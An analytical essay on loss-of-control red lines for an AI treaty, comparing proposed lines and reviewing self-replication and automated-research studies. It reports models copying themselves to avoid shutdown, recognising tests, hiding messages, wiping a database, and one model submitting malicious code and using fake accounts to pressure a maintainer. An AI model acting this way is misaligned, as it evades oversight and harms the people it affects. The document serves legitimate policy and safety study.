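# Loss-of-control red lines in an AI treaty, and how capable AI could be beneath them

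## What a loss-of-control red line is, and why the permitted level of AI is uncertain

A red line is a limit that the parties to an agreement commit never to cross, whatever they might gain by crossing it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, in which states chose to forbid a risk outright instead of trying to manage it. Under a loss-of-control red line, states would agree that no one may build or run artificial intelligence (AI) that humans might be unable to control.

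Such an agreement would still leave open how capable AI could lawfully become while it was in force. That level, the permitted capability, matters to anyone who has to plan around the treaty, such as a health ministry or a chip maker. Nobody can state it in advance, partly because people mean different things by loss of control.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the term covered cases where recovery is very hard but achievable. The new wording includes them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency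 response scheme on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Other definitions set a much lower threshold. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and such a loss has already happened if the definition is read literally.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and sorts them into three degrees. Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain, as when a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and humans can stop it only with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. One example is an AI system that escalates a military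 conflict and sets off mutual bombing. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The playbook counts only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, which fits the 2026 definition fairly well.

The border between a deviation and loss of control is inexact, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. They classed eight of the 12 as bounded loss of control and four as strict. They set the lower border at about $1.4 billion, a figure taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national threats and adjusted for inflation. But the least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, so none of them is near the border. They also used a single dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart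 cannot show a disaster that is modest in size but impossible to stop.

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to tell when they lost it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. A treaty that simply forbade loss of control would therefore be hard to apply even after a breach, and in the strict case nobody would be left to apply it, so negotiators need a red line that comes before loss of control.

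### What a line can cover

They have several things to choose from, and two of them need some technical background.

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training runs text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) would need about 32 years to do 10^24 FLOP, though a thousand such chips could do it in under twelve days. A compute cap is a ban on training runs above some total.

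Training compute measures how much computation was used to train a model. Developers and outside testers find out what the finished model can do by running capability evaluations, in which they give it tasks and score the results. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to compare models. Others are more open-ended, such as when a "red team" of specialists looks for ways to make a model do something dangerous. A common summary figure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

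Heron is an invented model that its developer trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. When testers tell Heron to copy its own weights to another computer and start running there, it succeeds. It has never done this unasked, and it has harmed nobody so far. The developer's staff use Heron to design and run most of the experiments for its successor.

| What the line covers | Example of a rule | Where Heron stands |
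|---|---|---|
| An outcome | No AI may cause more than $1 billion of damage | Lawful |
| A behaviour | No AI may copy itself without permission | Lawful so far |
| A capability | No AI may be able to copy itself | Unlawful |
| An input | No training run may exceed a set number of FLOP | Unlawful at 10^24, lawful at 10^25 |
| A research activity | No one may use AI to do AI research | Unlawful as its developer uses it |

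The behavioural line permits Heron and the capability line forbids it, because Heron can copy itself without permission but has not done so. Under the behavioural line, Heron becomes unlawful the first time it does this, even if the model itself has not changed. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) applies the word "behavioural" to harmful uses of AI by people as well as to harmful acts by AI systems. For loss of control, the relevant behaviour is the system's own, as in the line on self-copying that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of scientists, has endorsed. A capability line applies earlier, but it also forbids some systems that would never have misbehaved.

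An outcome line can also be stated as a probability. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. They consider it the most principled kind because it concerns the harm itself, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision.

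The line on research activity restricts what people do. A hospital could use Heron to read scans without coming near the line, but the developer's own staff would breach it every working day. What the compute cap permits depends on where it is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the strict limits in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

When each quantity becomes known also matters. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, whereas evaluation results come only after development and effects on the world only after release. Outsiders can also check some quantities more easily than others. Another laboratory can repeat an evaluation, but confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers.

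### The gap between the measure and the danger

Of the lines in the table, only the one on outcomes is about the harm that people fear. The rest use a proxy that negotiators can define and inspectors can check, in the hope that staying within the limit will prevent the harm. Koessler and colleagues write that training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, that capabilities are a better guide but harder to measure, and that risk itself is the hardest to measure. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

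If negotiators base the red line on capability, they will have to know which capabilities lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, and how much of them is too much. Stix and colleagues looked for a consensus on each and found none.

The lists of dangerous capabilities overlap only partly. The 2025 edition of the international report and the European code both include deception and self-replication, but only the report includes persuasion and skill at cyberattacks. Some entries in the code, such as power-seeking, are behaviours rather than capabilities. Researchers also disagree about what the shared terms cover. Both lists include "autonomous replication and adaptation", for example, but researchers dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself for the danger to arise.

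Stix and colleagues compared the thresholds that two companies had set for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A system would meet Google DeepMind's if developers had used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. Because one threshold concerns a single job and the other the pace of a whole field, a model could easily cross one without crossing the other. Neither company had framed its threshold in terms of loss of control.

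Capabilities can also be more dangerous in combination. A system that is moderately good at both deception and hacking may be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them, and separate limits on each capability would miss it. Jackson and colleagues show how quickly the number of possible interactions grows in a formal risk model. Five parameters make ten pairs that might interact, and ten parameters make 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

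There may be no single level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that provides the opportunity. If that is right, a capability that is tolerable in a well-guarded laboratory could be intolerable in a military network. Jackson and colleagues similarly call capabilities sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

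Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They describe existing thresholds as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based", and give the example of "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a real worry but doesn't specify how much help is too much. Courts routinely apply vague words like "reasonable", but rival states would have to agree between themselves on what "meaningful" means, quite possibly during a dispute over a particular model.

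The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a nuclear reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability, and combining them. This method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine can fail. General-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed, so Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method can be applied to it without a good deal of adaptation. They describe what a replacement would need but leave some questions unresolved.

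Negotiators could instead stipulate a precise line, such as a score on a benchmark. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 AI researchers about red lines in August and September 2025, and the answers were split. One difficulty was what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Another participant warned that lines set too early could hold back beneficial work, and that lines set too late are useless when people need them. In favour of red lines, a former researcher at a leading company called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". For governments that do not trust each other, a crude rule that everyone can understand may well be worth more than a subtle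 one. That advantage depends on agreement about what the rule is for, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that people dispute the significance of capability thresholds even as AI systems reach them.

Measuring a model's capabilities adds further uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Some models also recognise tests and act differently in them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that the results were not reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often remarked that it might be under evaluation. The *Consensus* also repeats the international report's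 judgement that present systems are not capable enough to cause loss of control. Their level of capability is therefore the nearest thing to a known safe level, but given the limits of the tests, the judgement is better treated as informed opinion than as a measurement.

A treaty meant to stop anyone from building uncontrollable AI has to apply before the system is finished. This pushes negotiators back towards training compute, which they can know in time but which is the poorest guide to risk among the measures that Koessler and colleagues compare. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques developers can use to reach the capabilities of the most advanced models while staying below a training compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. Finke (2026) also notes in *International Agreements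 to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

How quickly they would improve is uncertain. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) imply that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A rival trying to match Heron a year later would need about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate, or about 8 × 10^22 at the fast rate. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the slow rate would mean that training a model as capable as Heron stayed unlawful for that year. At the fast rate, a developer could lawfully train one using about a twelfth of the permitted compute.

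## The red lines scientists and campaigners have proposed

Most of the red lines that scientists and campaigners have proposed describe something AI should never do, or never be able to do, without giving a FLOP figure or any other number. Governments would have to turn these descriptions into rules, so small differences in wording greatly affect how capable AI could lawfully become.

### The Beijing statement

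In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. The list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is not exhaustive, and the scientists planned to add to it at later meetings.

The line on replication and improvement prohibits any AI system that is able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new AI system of similar or greater ability counts as copying or improving. The word "able" makes this a limit on capability, although people often discuss it as a rule about behaviour.

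How much the line forbids depends on what "able" means. If it means skill, then Heron, the invented model that copied itself when testers told it to, is unlawful, because it has the same skill whether or not anyone has given approval. If it means what a system could achieve in its actual surroundings, Heron's developer could keep it lawful by guarding the weights well enough. The line also requires human assistance as well as approval, so a project in which AI systems design and train the next model with no human help would breach it even if a company's managers had approved the project. AI that helps human researchers stays lawful, though IDAIS gave no figure for how much the humans have to contribute.

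The line on power-seeking prohibits any AI system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". It restricts behaviour and sets no limit on capability, so a system that could seize power remains lawful as long as it doesn't try. The word "unduly" is hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives some awkward cases, such as a system that gets itself more computing power to finish a harmless job for a user. One definition the article suggests is an action that gives the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which would probably cover getting computing power for the harmless job too.

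The red line on weapons mainly concerns misuse by people. It forbids AI that substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions. An AI chemistry tutor would still be lawful if it gave students no more help towards a weapon than a textbook does.

The red line on cyberattacks again limits capability. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The line doesn't cover minor attacks or tools that work only under close human direction. But a model good enough to defend a bank's network without supervision probably has much of the skill needed to attack one, so the line could rule out some very useful systems.

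The line on deception protects the other four by forbidding AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross them. It still allows a system to lie to its users or occasionally fool a tester. This limit on capability is perhaps the hardest of the five to enforce, because a system skilled enough at deception would pass the test meant to detect that skill.

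IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The methods it suggested range from "rigorous empirical evaluations" to mathematical proofs, which are very different standards. The OECD article says that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove compliance, and recommends that those who fail redesign their systems. The standard of proof may well affect permitted capability more than the lines themselves. Under the same five lines, a treaty that demanded something close to proof could forbid nearly every current model, while one that accepted ordinary evaluations could permit most of them.

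### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. Some signatories, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the red lines would bind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

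The signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The text they signed contains no specific red line. The organisers gave examples in a separate Q&A, where they noted that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them. A signature therefore shows that someone supports having red lines, but shows little about where they think the lines should be.

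Two of the examples directly concern loss of control. One is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to the Chinese and US scientists, but it is worded more loosely than the Beijing statement because it allows small improvements and requires only human authorisation, not human help. A company whose managers approved a fully automated research project would breach the Beijing line but could argue that it had complied with this one. This difference matters a lot because automated research could raise AI capability very quickly.

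The other example is the "termination principle", a ban on developing AI that people could not switch off immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. Whether they could switch it off depends on the computers and staff as well as the AI, so the ban would allow AI of any capability if the off switch works. The principle comes from guidelines published in 2018, which required a system to be shut down once control could no longer be ensured. The organisers turned this into a ban on building the system. Their version applies earlier, but it requires someone to judge, while the system is still under control, whether shutdown would work after control was lost.

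At The Future Society's Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately to discuss what AI should never do. They included people from government AI safety institutes and leading AI companies, though the meeting's rules keep individual views anonymous. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists the red lines that gained notable support, with a warning that they do not represent full consensus. Three of them are about loss of control.

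The first would ban models from updating their own weights in real time. Participants worried that AI companies would automate their research until progress was too fast to oversee, but the ban would do little to prevent this. A company could comply while having AI systems design, train and test every new model, as long as each model's weights stayed fixed after training. Taken literally, the ban would also cover a spam filter that keeps learning from new mail.

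Another line would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, and to large financial or cloud computing services. It wouldn't limit how capable a model is, so even a superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks) could be lawful as long as it had no such access. Participants doubted that such restrictions would hold, since a capable model might persuade people to get it what it needs.

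The remaining line concerns steganography, in which models hide messages inside ordinary-looking output. The report proposes banning secret coordination by this means in its chapter on loss of control, which is a behavioural line, and banning the deployment of any model that shows the capability in its chapter on cyberattacks.

Participants also pointed out that AI systems already help improve other AI systems, and that this is a matter of degree, so any limit on it will look arbitrary. They considered US–China coordination a precondition for any universal red line on loss of control. Many preferred to work through existing laws and coalitions for now rather than wait for a treaty.

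The Call's deadline is less than four weeks away and will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list. Even under that plan, the year would have ended with a UN resolution or a ministerial statement to open negotiations, well short of the agreement they had asked for. By July they reported six workshops and contact with diplomats from over twenty countries, but states had not agreed to any new line. The only event left on The Future Society's 2026 calendar is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

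### Whether these are lines at all

Critics of the Call doubted that its examples were really red lines. In their view, a red line needs a threshold whose crossing is obvious to everyone and leads governments to take drastic action. They saw no such threshold for self-replication, because models keep getting better at the tasks involved. They also thought AI had already crossed some of the other lines. People use it for mass surveillance, for example, and it arguably gives some help with weapons of mass destruction.

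One critic invented three bad red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial part of the population, and saw no difference in form between these and the organisers' examples. The critic expected conflict once signatories discovered that they had each endorsed something different.

The organisers conceded that lines on what AI systems do have a troublesome grey area, but replied that safety limits elsewhere are arbitrary too. Nothing special happens when the yearly chance of a disaster at a nuclear plant reaches one in 10,000, but the industry still needs a figure. They suggested that a treaty could leave the exact thresholds to a technical body, which would update them as the science improved. They also pointed to thresholds that companies have written for themselves. Under one of OpenAI's, the company would halt further development if adequate safeguards were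 not yet in place and AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, keeping up that pace for several months.

The OECD article describes a way to shrink the grey area. Experts first agree on which cases are clearly acceptable and which are clearly not, then work through the ones in between until little doubt remains. That seems feasible for self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions, but much harder for power-seeking.

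The organisers are right that an arbitrary limit can work, as speed limits do. But self-improvement, unlike speed, has no agreed measure. If a technical body sets the thresholds later, states will have to sign before they know what level of AI the treaty permits. The organisers also accepted some of the vagueness in order to get more signatories. They left the word "extinction" out of the Call because they believed it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing.

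### Bans defined by outcome

Other campaigners want to prohibit superintelligence itself, which they tend to define by what it could do to people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, one supporter argues that superintelligence would by definition be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (2026), which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the UK, defines superintelligence in more legal terms, as AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

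*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) makes the main legal objection, which is that a ban on whatever AI could lead to human extinction would apply only after the harm was done. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. Laws on other serious dangers take effect earlier. European regulators, for example, can fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data. Nuclear agreements rely on measurable thresholds, such as 8 kg of plutonium or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, rather than a ban on "weapons that might end humanity". The lawyer wants equally precise thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities.

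An obvious reply is that the law often uses fuzzy terms. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended, which nobody can observe directly. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 still works fairly well, largely because Parliament worded it broadly.

The lawyer answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. Murderers also go to prison, whereas a ban on AGI would probably follow the EU's AI Act and rely on fines, which companies can treat as a cost of doing business. Multinationals already arrange their taxes to stay just inside the letter of the law. The lawyer thinks the world could not risk an AGI ban that companies had "80% avoided".

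Two comments on the essay complicate this. A reader who works in Tokyo described how Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes schemes that break the spirit of the law. It publishes guidance, but the guidance doesn't protect a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith, so companies have good reason to stay well back from the line. Another reader cited the US ban on assault weapons, which listed forbidden features in detail. Many of these had more to do with how military a gun looked than with how deadly it was, and powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. So precision doesn't guarantee that a line serves its purpose, and a vague line can work if a strong, trusted authority enforces it. Japan has such an authority for tax, but rival states would have to create one for AI, so the case for precise thresholds is stronger in a treaty than in domestic law.

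The objection is only partly fair to ControlAI's draft. Its definition depends on what a system *can* do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for the damage. But it would still be very hard to prove that an AI system could defeat the army when it has never tried. The draft therefore includes offences that apply much earlier. It names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Anyone who deliberately works to make an AI system materially better at using one of these skills with little human direction would commit a crime. So would anyone who pursues automated AI research in which people do not approve each main stage in advance. Individuals could go to prison for life, which also answers the complaint about fines.

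These offences would nearly freeze the four skills at their level on the day the law took effect. AI could still improve at reading medical scans. But ministers would also have to make rules about other abilities that carry over to those four, and better programming very likely makes AI better at hacking. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it meaningful, which is again vague. Depending on how strictly ministers and experts read the law, permitted capability could keep rising in most fields or hardly rise at all.

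*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This second threshold is much lower than superintelligence in the usual sense, and a system could meet it without being a danger to anyone.

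The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill in September 2026. It would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass, because bills of this type very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill, though ministers were open to narrower measures on national security.

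### One event, several wordings

In July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) states that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The proposed red lines apply to this incident as follows.

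| Line | Did the model cross it? |
|---|---|
| IDAIS: copying or improving itself | No sign of either |
| IDAIS: power-seeking | Arguably, through the fake accounts |
| IDAIS: cyberattacks | Unclear, since it attacked but caused no serious loss |
| IDAIS: deception | Probably not, since it deceived a maintainer and not its designers or regulators |
| *Global Call*: termination principle | No sign that the testers could not stop it |
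| The Future Society: access to infrastructure and money | Unclear, since it had internet access but perhaps no large cloud or financial service |
| ControlAI: superintelligence | No |
| ControlAI: precursor skills | Possibly, but the offence would lie in how the developer trained it |

The cyberattack red line depends on what a model is able to do, so an attack that did no harm is weak evidence of whether the model crossed it. Someone would have to estimate how much damage the malicious code could have done if the maintainer had accepted it, and decide whether that damage would count as "serious". They would also have to decide how autonomously the model acted in an exercise that humans had set up.

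The model arguably crossed the red line on power-seeking, because it used fake accounts to gain influence over a stranger. But the influence may have been only a means to complete its task. The model might also have mistaken the stranger for part of the exercise, although the attack rate did not fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person.

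So the vaguest of the Beijing lines fits the July attack best, and self-replication, which is easier to define, doesn't apply to it. If negotiators kept only the lines that are easy to test, they might well end up with a treaty that the attack would not have breached.

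## Testing two lines: self-replication and automated AI research

Researchers have tried to measure how close AI is to two of the proposed red lines, those on self-replication and automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human labour. Some researchers believe AI crossed the self-replication line in 2024, while others doubt that the models tested could replicate outside a laboratory. On automated research, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, and it kept releasing new models.

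### Early tests of self-replication

In December 2024, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the self-replication line (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to a scaffold, which is software that lets a model type commands into a computer and read the results. Then they told it to replicate itself on the same device and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if it produced a copy that worked like the original and could keep running without it. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

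Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds between a quarter and three quarters of the time could easily score five out of ten. But the red line in the Beijing statement depends only on whether a system can copy itself, and a few clear successes are arguably enough to show that.

The models were still quite limited. In three trials, Llama never worked out how to copy itself. It sometimes did not account for the copy needing its own running model, and set up a dummy program instead. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault.

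OpenAI and Google had already tested much stronger models, o1 and Gemini, and given them the lowest risk rating for self-replication. Pan and colleagues mostly followed the companies' method, but they changed the scaffold so that the model planned three steps ahead and listed what it still lacked. They chose downloadable models because a copy of o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by switching the servers off.

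*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), a larger study, tested 32 systems ten times each and found that 11 could replicate. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A model with 14 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. Only systems that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, succeeded. This suggests that self-replication comes with general ability. If so, developers may find it hard to build a generally capable model that can't self-replicate, and a capability line on self-replication would work much like a cap on general capability.

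The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from a very different test, RepliBench. Each of its 20 evaluations covers part of what a model would need to do to spread across the internet, which is to get hold of the weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto new machines and stay there. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and another is to buy computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and to stay there.

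The institute concluded that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, almost the opposite of the Fudan study's headline claim. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* attributes part of the difference to depth and breadth. Pan and colleagues tested one task from start to finish, while RepliBench tests many separate skills without requiring a model to use them all in sequence. The review rated the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies' results conflicted. No model in either study kept replicating against realistic obstacles, such as people trying to detect it.

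A model can score well on separate tasks and still be unlikely to finish the whole job. If it passed each of RepliBench's four stages 60% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four only about 13% of the time. Pan and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by giving the model a device it could already use.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on the step they share. Qwen copied itself and started the copy in nine out of ten trials, yet much stronger models struggled with that stage of RepliBench. The most likely explanation is that RepliBench tests it under harder conditions. A treaty would therefore have to specify the test conditions as well as the skill.

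### Self-replication in 2026

Loss of control would require several capabilities, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not yet combine them over long periods and in real-world settings. In May, Palisade Research, a security laboratory, showed models combining several of them in a test network. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the model to break into another computer before it could copy anything there. Each target had a planted security flaw that the model had to find for itself. A run succeeded if the copy on the target machine answered requests.

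They ran the same test on three successive releases from each of two companies.

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Anthropic's models improved greatly in nine months, but there is no obvious point at which they became able to replicate themselves. They crossed the line in May 2025 if a single success counts, but not until February 2026 if a model has to succeed more than half the time. OpenAI's models had still not met that second standard in March 2026.

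The percentages also leave out runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15%. Leaving them out makes sense for a capability line, since a model that declines to copy itself may still be able to. Under a behavioural line, the refusals would count in the model's favour.

The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on company servers, so Air and colleagues had these models copy the weights of Qwen, an open model, which is not strictly self-replication. The open models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at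 the start and did not intervene again.

Self-replication would be much harder on real networks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers acknowledged that their target machines had weak defences and that they had told the models which ones to attack. In a simulator they built, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but the simulation had unlimited targets, and they called the result an upper limit. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly comparing the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly said that a model has to send about 100 gigabytes to every new machine, which even moderate monitoring would probably detect.

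That objection is weaker for small models. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published tests of whether models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models with under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese developer that signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

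Anthropic estimated that a model small enough to run on cheap devices could replicate itself by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. Such models are not about to spread widely on their own, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, but Anthropic's researchers advised people to prepare for a world in which they are "here to stay".

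### What a treaty would permit under each test

If inspectors used the Fudan test, a treaty against self-replication would forbid some 2024 models that run on a personal computer, as well as Heron, which copied itself when told to. Under the Palisade test, Claude Opus 4.6 would be unlawful, but models from a year earlier might be lawful if the treaty tolerated an occasional success. A test that required the model to survive on a well-defended network might permit much stronger systems, since none of these studies shows a model doing that. The capability permitted under the same wording would therefore differ by several generations of models, depending on the test.

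A lenient test would allow more useful AI but give less warning. By the time a model can survive against real defenders, inspectors may be unable to contain it during testing. The review of the evidence similarly argues that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without acting irresponsibly. A strict test avoids this problem, but it would come too late for the open models that have already passed it, because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies.

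The models in the main trials also broke no rule against copying themselves without approval, because the researchers had told them to replicate. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence so far of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously, but two studies from that year found something close to it. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without instructions. In the other study, cited by Air and colleagues, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running.

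Not all of these cases are clearly misconduct. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an AI system has deployed, and researchers watch whether the system copies itself in response. Engineers routinely start extra copies of ordinary software to keep a service available. A model that does the same might be escaping control or carrying out its assigned task, and inspectors would need to know what its operator had authorised to tell which.

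While models were getting better at these tests, the companies gave replication less weight in their safety policies, as Air and colleagues describe. Anthropic's policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, so the skill no longer delays a release. These changes may be reasonable, since a model that can copy itself is not necessarily dangerous. But a company can change a voluntary threshold whenever it chooses, whereas a party to a treaty would normally need the others to agree.

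### How to word a threshold for automated research

Automated AI research produces nothing as easy to look for as a running copy, and companies have defined different thresholds for it. Some base the threshold on how much of their staff's work AI could do. Anthropic, for example, chose the job of an entry-level researcher. Others, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have based it on how much faster AI progress becomes.

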